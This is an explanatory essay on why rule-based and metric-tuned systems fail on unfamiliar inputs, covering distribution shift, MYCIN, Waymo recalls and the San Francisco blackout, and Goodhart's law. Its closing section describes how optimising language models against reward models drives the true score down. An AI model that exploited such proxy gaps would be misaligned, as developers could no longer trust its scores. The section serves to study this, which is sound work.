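# Why systems built from explicit rules and measured targets fail on unfamiliar inputs, and how to monitor for it

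## What legible systems are and what it means for one to be brittle

A legible system is one whose behaviour a person can read from explicit rules, judge by a stated measure, or follow through an understandable structure. Examples include tax tables, exam mark schemes, credit scores, and many of the programs that approve loans or filter mail. These systems can work very well on the cases their designers had in mind but fail badly on a case nobody foresaw, often with no sign of the failure. Engineers call a system that fails in this way brittle. People disagree about whether legibility itself makes a system brittle, and the two ideas need separate definitions before that dispute makes much sense.

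The political scientist James C. Scott gave "legibility" much of its present meaning. His essay on how states see the people they govern, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), describes a small road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. This works for the locals because each name is the road's destination. An ambulance dispatcher can't use either name, because several other towns nearby have their own Durham Road. The state therefore labels it Route 77 on its maps. Any stranger can find Route 77, but the number leaves out where the road goes, which is what the locals most wanted from the name.

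### Three kinds of legibility

The plainest kind of legibility comes from explicit rules. If a car park charges nothing for the first hour and three pounds for each hour after that, any driver can work out the bill before parking. Software can be legible in the same way. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes conventional automatic braking, in which designers decide how the car will respond to its radar and its speed, write those decisions into code, and reviewers can compare the code with the decisions.

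A measured target makes a system legible in a different way, by letting people judge its results without understanding how it produces them. Few users of a spam filter could explain how it works, but anyone can count the junk messages that reach the inbox and the genuine ones that go missing. The maker can tune the filter until those counts look good, and buyers can use them to compare filters.

A model is also legible if a person can follow its structure, as with a nurse's chart that sorts patients using four yes-or-no questions. The chart qualifies even if a computer fitted it to hospital records, as long as a person can trace a patient's path through it. Under a strict test in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Weaker versions require only that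 each part of the model have a plain meaning, or that people understand the procedure that fitted it. The strict test limits a model's size, which is why the experiments in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) used standard decision trees of limited depth.

A system can have any one of these properties without the others. A benefits code with ten thousand clauses consists entirely of explicit rules, yet no official can hold it in mind. Lipton similarly points out that a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, which computes its answer through layers of fitted numbers. The nurse's chart may be easy to follow although nobody has ever counted how often it is wrong. A system can also combine readable and unreadable parts, as the essay *Limits to Legibility* illustrates with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. One part of AlphaGo searches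 through possible board positions, and a person can read that search move by move. The other part, a neural network that rates the positions, is mostly unreadable and more important. AlphaGo's makers could have had it display a few lines of play that agreed with the network's rating, but spectators might have found them convincing and still learned very little about why the program preferred a move.

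Readable parts can mislead in simple models as well. Lipton points out that in a model that predicts flu, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

People want legibility for practical reasons. They want to predict what a system will do to them, as the driver can with the car park. Auditors want to check that it treats people acceptably, and an accuracy figure helps little with that. When a decision does harm, somebody has to find out who or what was responsible, then correct the fault without breaking the rest. European law supports some of these demands. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerns an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company turned away after an automated credit check. The court held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand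 and challenge the decision. Mondaq's legal commentary *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points to paragraph 59 of the judgment, under which handing over a complex formula does not, alone, meet this duty. Lipton finds that people make such demands to see inside a model when its measured score leaves out something they care about.

A hypothetical insurer settles small claims by a published scorecard. The scorecard gives points for facts on the claim form, and the insurer pays if the total passes a stated threshold. The system is legible in all three senses, since the rules are explicit, a customer can add up the points, and the insurer states an error rate. The insurer receives 2,000 claims a day. The scorecard was wrong on 4% of last year's claims, which at this volume means 80 wrong decisions a day. Claims handlers can decide 500 referred claims a day, and investigators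 can fully check 50, establishing the right answer for each independently of the scorecard.

### When the cases change

The 4% figure describes last year's claims, so the insurer can rely on it this year only if this year's claims are similar. Statisticians describe this using a distribution, which is how often each kind of input occurs with each right answer. Here x is the input, everything on the claim form, and y is the right answer, pay or refuse. P(x) is how often each kind of claim arrives, P(y) is how often each answer is right, and P(y given x) is how often each answer is right among claims with the same x. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its kind was absent or very rare in the cases the designers used to build and test the system. Any difference between the old distribution and the new one is a shift, and a shift is harmful if it pushes the error rate beyond a tolerance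 the operator has stated.

Textbooks distinguish three standard kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y given x) stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. A cartoon cat still counts as a cat, but the program's training included no pictures like it.

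In label shift, the frequency of the answers, P(y), changes, but each answer still produces the same kinds of input. Diagnosis is the usual example, because diseases cause symptoms and a disease can become more common without changing its symptoms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people with flu have a fever and 10% of everyone else does. If ten people in a hundred have flu, then eight have flu and a fever, nine have a fever without flu, and a fever means flu 47% of the time. If an epidemic raises the number with flu to thirty in a hundred, then 24 have flu and a fever, seven have a fever without flu, and a fever means flu 77% of the time. So P(y given x), here the probability of flu given a fever, changes too. The table of shifts in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also distinguishes label shift by its unchanged P(x given y).

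Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input. The word people use for a soft drink varies across the United States, so a translation program that is right in one region may be wrong in another. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* ranks this as the hardest shift for any system that learns from data, because the change happens outside the data it learned from. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which every cat becomes a dog overnight and every dog a cat. The pictures would be exactly the same as before, so nobody could discover from them alone that a good classifier was now nearly always wrong.

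In practice, which of these categories a change falls into can depend on the form. Suppose a new kind of claim starts to reach the insurer. If the form has a field that sets these claims apart, P(x) has changed. If customers have to enter them under an old heading, the scorecard receives forms that look familiar but now often call for a different answer, so the same event counts as a change in P(y given x). If the old records contain nothing like the new claims, there is no old P(y given x) to compare with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing definition of concept shift breaks down in this case, so nobody can estimate it from data. The insurer then has to find out what the right answers for these claims are, rather than whether they have changed.

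### Two quantities that define brittleness

Engineers borrowed the word "brittle" from materials science, where it describes something hard that snaps under too much stress. *Brittle System Analysis*, a 1999 paper, defines brittleness as a system's performance inside its tolerance divided by its performance outside it. The insurer's scorecard is right on 96% of familiar claims. If it is right on only 60% of new ones, its brittleness is 1.6. This ratio doesn't measure whether anyone gets a warning.

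A more useful definition of brittleness uses two quantities. The first is the rise in error, which is the error rate on unfamiliar cases minus the rate on familiar ones. For the insurer, that is 40% minus 4%, or 36 percentage points. The second is the warned share, which is the proportion of errors on unfamiliar cases that come with some signal, such as a low confidence score or a referral to a person. The scorecard's warned share is zero because it produces a total for every claim and cannot mark one as strange. A system is brittle if the rise in error is large just outside familiar conditions, especially if the warned share is small. If e is the error rate on unfamiliar cases and w is the warned share, the fraction of those cases that the system gets wrong without warning is e × (1 − w). For the scorecard, that is 40 in every 100. If it had the same error rate but flagged three quarters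 of its errors, the figure would be 10.

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, use the term silent failures for classifier errors that the confidence score fails to flag. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, use a closely related measure, the share of all cases that a system both accepts and gets wrong. They note that deployed image classifiers commonly accept confident answers automatically, so confident errors are accepted too.

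The two quantities need not improve together. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests them separately in 15 language models working as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as databases and web browsers. "Robustness" covers whether performance declines gracefully or abruptly when conditions change, and "predictability" covers whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Most models performed well when tools broke or data formats changed. But on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, the models' confidence had become no better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it had become worse.

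Brittleness is also different from plain inaccuracy. A scorecard that got 40% of every kind of claim wrong would be useless, but it would not be brittle, and the insurer would find out on the first day. Nor does the most accurate model have to be the sturdiest. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026) — *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026)

 contains a comparison of models on four datasets about income and credit, with fragility measured by how fast a model's margin of decision shrinks as pieces of the input go missing. The model with the best standard score was also the least fragile on only one of the four. The unfamiliar case need not be exotic, either. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, rewording the input without changing its meaning cut scores by up to about 21%.

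Lohn doubted both parts of the common view that AI systems work well inside their limits and collapse outside them. The leading image classifiers of 2020 failed on more than 1% of images, even images like those they were trained on. A system that handled ten images a second would have needed an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet the loosest aviation standard, one failure in a thousand hours. To test the second part, Lohn ran five networks on a thousand photographs damaged in ten ways, including blur, noise and darkening, at ten strengths each. Accuracy usually declined gradually and seldom dropped suddenly. Speech recognition behaved similarly. One system got 3.1% of words wrong on news text read aloud and 22.9% wrong on speech with Indian accents, while human transcribers went from 5.0% to 22.2%.

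The networks are old, but the point about errors inside the design range still holds. The finding of a gradual decline is harder to generalise. Blur can increase gradually, and one would expect accuracy to fall gradually with it, whereas a new kind of case can appear all at once. Bungert and colleagues tested a classifier of skin lesions and averaged its error rate as they removed the least confident cases one by one. The average was 0.5% for familiar images, 0.8% for images from other clinics, and 49% for types of lesion that they had kept out of the training data.

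### How an average hides the failure

The new kind of claim now makes up 5% of the insurer's stream, or 100 claims a day.

| | Claims a day | Error rate | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar claims | 1,900 | 4% | 76 |
| New kind of claim | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| All claims | 2,000 | 5.8% | 116 |

The error rate on the new claims is ten times the rate on familiar ones, yet the overall rate has risen only from 4% to 5.8%, because each group counts in proportion to its size (0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.8%). The new claims are a twentieth of the total but account for about a third of the mistakes. Lohn's point still holds in the same table, since familiar claims produce 76 of the 116 wrong decisions.

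Averages hide weak spots in real systems too. In *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), a study of programs that detect fake news, one detector averaged 88.65% accuracy but scored 97.37% on military stories and 75.00% on science. Two others had nearly equal averages, 91.58% and 91.63%, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% on their weakest subjects. Medical researchers call this problem hidden stratification, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a system that reads scans with high overall accuracy but consistently misses a rare, aggressive cancer.

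The insurer would know the 5.8% figure only if it had checked answers for this year's claims. It still could not tell from that figure alone where to look, because an even rise of 1.8 points across every kind of claim would produce the same number but call for a different repair.

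## How explicit rules fail on cases their authors did not foresee

The insurer can't learn from an error rate why its scorecard gets so many of the new claims wrong. But because the rules are explicit, someone can take one bad decision and go through the scorecard line by line, looking for the line that produced it. There may be no rule for the case, a rule may apply but fail to serve its purpose, or two rules may conflict. Or every rule may be sound and the fault may be in the fallback, which is what the system does when it should not decide alone. These failures look different from outside, and only some give any warning.

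### No rule applies

Much of the early thinking about brittle software concerned expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge, usually as explicit rules. John McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their planned scope and usually did not detect when a case exceeded their limits. His main example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN prompted doctors for the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and suspected bacteria, then recommended antibiotics. Each rule had a pattern and an action. If the pattern matched the facts gathered, the program carried out the action; otherwise, it tried another rule. When doctors used MYCIN as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists.

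MYCIN had no rules for the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, because medical researchers came to understand them only after the program was finished. A doctor who typed in a bacterium that MYCIN lacked got the reply "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but fairly safe, since the doctor knew at once to look elsewhere.

A system that must always produce an answer gives no such signal. On the insurer's scorecard, a new kind of claim with no line of its own gets its total from the other lines. A moving car can't return "unrecognized response" either, because it needs some speed and direction at every moment. In both cases an observer sees an ordinary decision. Whether a gap in the rules is visible therefore depends on the default the designers chose.

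### A rule applies but its purpose does not

If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy pointed out that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then.

MYCIN correctly matched the bacterium to a drug that works against it. Its developers wanted to cure patients, and killing the bacteria was a good way to do that for the infections they had in mind. But cholera damages the intestines, and the patient can die from loss of fluid while the antibiotic is still working. MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. As McCarthy also noted, it did not predict what a treatment would do, so it could not compare the likely result with what the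 patient needed.

An observer would see MYCIN promptly recommend a drug for a familiar organism, much as it did when it was right. Asking MYCIN to explain its reasoning might not help, because the explanation would presumably have been accurate: the drug does kill the organism. A doctor would catch the mistake by knowing something about cholera that the program did not, so the two together were less brittle than the program alone. McCarthy accepted that most doctors would catch it, and thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood its limits.

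### Why nobody can list every exception

Adding an exception for cholera to the rule that recommends tetracycline alone would fix this case, but the rule would still have other exceptions. McCarthy called this the qualification problem, meaning that nobody can list all the conditions under which a rule holds. Birds can fly, for example, but penguins and ostriches can't, and neither can a bird that has lost certain feathers. More exceptions may turn up later, and some will have exceptions of their own.

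The number of possible cases grows quickly. For example, each yes-or-no question added to a claim form doubles the number of ways to fill it in.

| Yes-or-no questions | Possible forms | Time to receive each one once, at 2,000 claims a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about half a day |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 17 months |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 1,470 years |

The times assume that no two customers ever fill in the form alike, so the real ones would be much longer.

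Rule writers don't need a separate line for each form. A rule that uses three of the 20 questions covers every combination of the other 17, which is 131,072 forms, and eight such rules can cover all of them. This works only if the other 17 answers make no difference. Nobody has looked at most of those forms to check, and a case like cholera arises when one of the ignored answers matters. The table also depends on somebody having picked the right questions. McCarthy observed in *Concepts of Logical AI* that a person decides which phenomena to take into account before building a formal theory. The insurer's form has this weakness if it lacks a field for the new kind of claim.

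McCarthy's own remedy was circumscription, which lets a program assume that the only exceptions are those its stated facts require. The program concludes that a bird can fly unless something in its database makes that bird an exception, so a programmer can list penguins as an exception later without rewriting the rule about birds. But somebody still has to find each exception. Until the programmer lists penguins, the program will conclude that a penguin can fly, without flagging the conclusion as uncertain.

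### Two rules conflict

A car park that gives the first hour free may also charge a full day's fee for a lost ticket. A driver who loses the ticket after twenty minutes comes under both rules. Unless the operator has settled which rule takes precedence, the bill may depend on what the attendant decides, or on the order in which a programmer wrote two lines of code.

In 2025, two rules conflicted in the robotaxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet. The cars were supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but Waymo had also designed them to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. Waymo described the problem in a recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. A car that had stopped for a bus could determine that it might be impeding the bus, and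 move off while the lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

Waymo's cars had avoided impeding priority vehicles for some time without this problem. It appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing buses. The company knows of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour.

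A bystander would have seen a car obey one rule and then break it for no apparent reason. The car's record might contain a sensible reason for each movement, first to stop for the bus and then to get out of its way. One such event could look like a fluke, and Waymo found the cause only after the events became more frequent. Testing the old features when they were new would not have revealed the conflict, because it emerged after a change to a different part of the software.

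### The rule is right but the fallback cannot cope

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars follow a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote human assistant before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

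A Waymo manager testified at a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars got through the early part of the blackout without much trouble, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By evening they had met many more dark signals, and requests were arriving faster than the staff could answer them. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. The company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for its fleet across all cities, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Some cars waited in traffic for an answer. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, with some cars stopping more than once.

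At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on the way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at about 6 p.m., according to the timeline in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

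A bystander at a crossing would have seen a car waiting for an answer with its hazard lights on, as its designers had intended. The clearest evidence of the failure was in Waymo's control centre, in the number of unanswered requests and the time each one took. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. At the March hearing, Waymo cited 88% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. That figure could be correct, but it does not measure what happens when hundreds of cars need help on the same evening.

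### Exceptions with a common cause

A team that can handle unrelated exceptions may fall far behind when the exceptions share a cause. Suppose the insurer starts to refer doubtful claims to its handlers, who can decide 500 a day. It receives 2,000 claims a day, each with a one-in-five chance of being doubtful, so the handlers receive 400 on an average day. If the claims are independent, meaning that doubt about one doesn't make doubt about another more likely, the standard deviation of daily referrals is √(2,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 18. The number of referrals will fall between about 364 and 436 on 19 days out of 20, and should exceed 500 less than once in a million days.

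Suppose a storm closes the local repair shops, and half of all claims arrive without an estimate and need a referral. The handlers receive 1,000 claims a day and decide only 500. After three days, 1,500 claims are waiting, which is three days' work even if no more come in. Yet three storm days raise the year's average from 400 referrals a day to only 405, so a manager who looked at that average would see no reason to hire anyone.

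The blackout had the same effect on Waymo's requests as the storm has on these claims. One power failure darkened many signals at once, and the cars that met them followed the same cautious procedure. Unlike a delayed claim, a stopped car also blocks other cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and argued that it may be hard to free them in the right order if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also suggested that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. The hotline was not a separate safeguard, since Waymo told the city that the same surge of requests had slowed its answers to first responders.

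Lost phone service may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, and CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. At the hearing, the company declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars or how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed.

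Waymo has since changed the procedure so that, in a regional outage, it can instruct the fleet to cross dark signals without asking anyone (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The change should prevent another such flood of requests, but it removes a human check at those crossings. It does not address other events that affect many cars at once. Koopman argued that regulators should now require some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*). In July 2026, after gridlock involving Waymo cars at San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, the mayor asked California for new standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*).

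### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's recalls in 2026 involved hazards that most drivers would recognise. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be impassable, slowed down, and carried on. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later.

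On the same day, Waymo narrowed the operating domain (the written conditions under which the cars are meant to work) of all 3,791 driverless cars to keep them away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This was an interim measure, and NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the full remedy. In May, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*), which suggests that the first restrictions had not been enough. Several Waymo cars stalled in traffic when streets flooded in San Francisco that November (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026).

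The work zone problem also came back in April 2026, when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some mitigations in place. Then on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the work zone. The recall covered 3,871 cars, and by 29 June Waymo had updated every car that could drive without a human.

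Just over four months later, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another active work zone. The next day, one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported. Waymo also stopped freeway service in the rest of the country.

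On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, which together covered its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished that update on 6 November, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported. The second recall followed a crash in May. A car had stopped on an officer's signal, but it moved forward and hit another vehicle after cross-traffic hid the officer from view, according to the summary in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

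The flood and work zone filings do not establish which type of rule failure, if any, caused those events. They record what the cars did, how many cars Waymo recalled, and what the company changed, but Waymo left the field for the cause blank on both forms. The officer's signal, for instance, looks like an instruction with no rule about how long it lasts, but the filings do not confirm this. Robotaxi software combines parts that engineers write with parts that learn from data. In the work zones, a learned part may have failed to recognise the cones, or the software may have recognised them and ranked another hazard higher. In the second case, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether an engineer wrote that ranking or a model learned it. The school bus filing supports a firmer conclusion because Waymo named the two aims that clashed, though it did not specify which parts of the software were explicit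 rules.

### The case for rules

Defenders of explicit rules can reply that people can find the gaps by reading. McCarthy could find the cholera problem without a patient dying, because the list of things MYCIN represented did not include death. Reviewers can also look for conflicts between rules. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, and a small team could decide which rule should take priority in each pair within a few days. Reviewers have no comparable list for a large neural network.

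Explicit rules become harder to inspect as they multiply. The benefits code with ten thousand clauses has nearly 50 million pairs of clauses. Inspection also depends on what the inspector knows. McCarthy knew how cholera kills, but a reviewer without that knowledge could have read every rule in MYCIN and found nothing wrong.

Explicit rules also make corrections easier to state and review. Waymo could describe its fix for the school bus conflict in one sentence, saying that its cars would no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. It installed the new software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. That speed came more from central control than from rules, since a company can send out a new version of a learned model just as quickly. Central control also spreads mistakes, as it did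 when Waymo sent out the faulty release through its normal updates.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school bus fix had failed, after numerous further incidents. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix, but this doesn't show that the fix was useless, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months beforehand and about a year had passed since. If the cars met stopped buses equally often throughout, a fix that halved the rate of violations would still leave three quarters of them in the later period. The count shows that violations continued, but investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the fix to judge how much it helped.

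## How a measured target comes apart from its purpose

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they care about. For example, the number of times a Waymo car passes a stopped school bus is a proxy for children's safety. Any system that engineers tune to a number has some gap between the proxy and the purpose, and a reviewer can't find the gap by reading the rules, because there may be no faulty rule.

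Describing the purpose in more detail seldom closes the gap between target and purpose, because purposes have the same qualification problem as rules. As Schneier and Raghavan point out in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't have to rule out a bag of raw beans or a cup taken from a stranger. Designers therefore settle for a number that tracks what they want, at least in the cases they have seen.

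The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four versions. Causal Goodhart occurs when the person in charge acts on the system in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people game the measure, as staff might game a monitor's alarm limit. Regressional and extremal Goodhart can occur when someone only selects cases by their score, and these two versions explain most failures on unfamiliar inputs.

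### When the score contains an error

Suppose a measure M is the sum of V, what a case is really worth, and E, an error that has nothing to do with V. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a case scores 4, V and E are equally likely to have supplied the larger part, so each contributes 2 on average. For any two independent bell curves centred on zero, the formula is

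expected V given M = M × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Here the variances are equal, so the expected value is M/2.

This is regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably play better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. The harm is limited because a higher score still means a higher expected value, and anyone who knows the two variances can correct for the error in advance.

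The correction fails if the error has heavier tails than the value, that is, if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values. Suppose 99 errors in 100 are as before, but the other one comes from a bell curve ten times as wide, as could happen if a clerk occasionally misplaced a decimal point.

| Score | Average value if all errors are ordinary | Average value if one error in 100 is wide |
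|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

The two columns are almost the same up to a score of 4. Above that, the value in the last column falls sharply. A case with an ordinary error can score 6 only if V and E are both unusually large, but a wide error can easily produce a 6 by itself. About nine in ten of the cases that score 6 therefore have a wide error, and their real value is close to the average, which is zero.

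Searching through more cases makes this worse. Among ten cases, there is usually none with a wide error, so the top scorer is probably a good case. Among 1,000, about ten have a wide error, and the top scorer is nearly always one of them.

In this example the average value eventually rises again, by about a hundredth of a point for each extra point of score, because even the wide error follows a bell curve. If the error has a heavier tail, the average may never rise again. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error is independent of the value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the expected value of cases above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises, so picking only the very highest scores is no better than picking at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds only a weak effect when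 the error is normal, but shows that an error with a power-law tail can make the measure and the goal negatively correlated.

It is a strong assumption that a measure's error is independent of the true value. A forger may fill in a claim form more carefully than an honest customer, and then the scores overstate the worst claims the most. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and constructs an example in which large errors accompany low values, so the worst cases get the highest scores. Lighter tails make the outcome worse in that example, so knowing how heavy the tails are isn't enough to predict how bad the outcome will be.

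### When the relationship itself changes

In extremal Goodhart, high scores come from conditions where the earlier relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two types.

The first is model insufficiency, where the measure relies on a simplification that was accurate enough on ordinary cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that an answer of x hundred words has a usefulness of x − 0.1x². Answers of 100 and 200 words then have a usefulness of 0.9 and 1.6, and a designer who has seen only short answers could reasonably score them at 0.8 points per hundred words. An answer of 1,000 words would score 8 points but have a usefulness of zero. The same formula applies at every length, but its squared term is too small to notice in short answers.

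A change in regime is harder to anticipate than model insufficiency, because the measure may be exactly right over the whole familiar range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Its readings on calmer days could be perfect, so checking them would not reveal the problem. With model insufficiency, more careful study of ordinary cases might have revealed the curve.

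Either failure can happen without any change outside the system. Someone who searches for high scores will find unusual cases, so the search itself causes the shift.

### Over-optimised reward models

Developers of language models have repeatedly run into this problem. They can't write a formula for a good answer, so they ask people to choose the better of two answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choice. They then use the reward model as the proxy, tuning the language model to score well with it.

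Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens next in their paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (fitted numbers) in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

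One of their methods was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. They measured how far this moved the answers from the model's usual ones by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

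where α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the gain disappears. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β, twice as far out. If choosing among 30 answers gave the best result, for instance, choosing among about 46,000 would lose the entire gain. Gao and colleagues arrived at the formula using n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Larger proxies and more data raised the peak.

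If the proxy's error had been independent and normal, the gold score would have kept rising along with the proxy score, as in the M/2 example. It fell instead, so Gao and colleagues mainly blamed extremal Goodhart, meaning that the search had produced answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer proxies. They varied the number of comparisons used for training from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score each proxy could reach. This score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under their theoretical limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm fitted the results barely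 better than the logarithm itself, but both fitted far better than a straight line. Collecting more preferences therefore delays over-optimisation, but each further improvement takes many more comparisons than the one before.

A proxy that does better on a fixed test may still be a worse training target. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used these judges to train models to write stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but the verdict-only judges produced better writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons.

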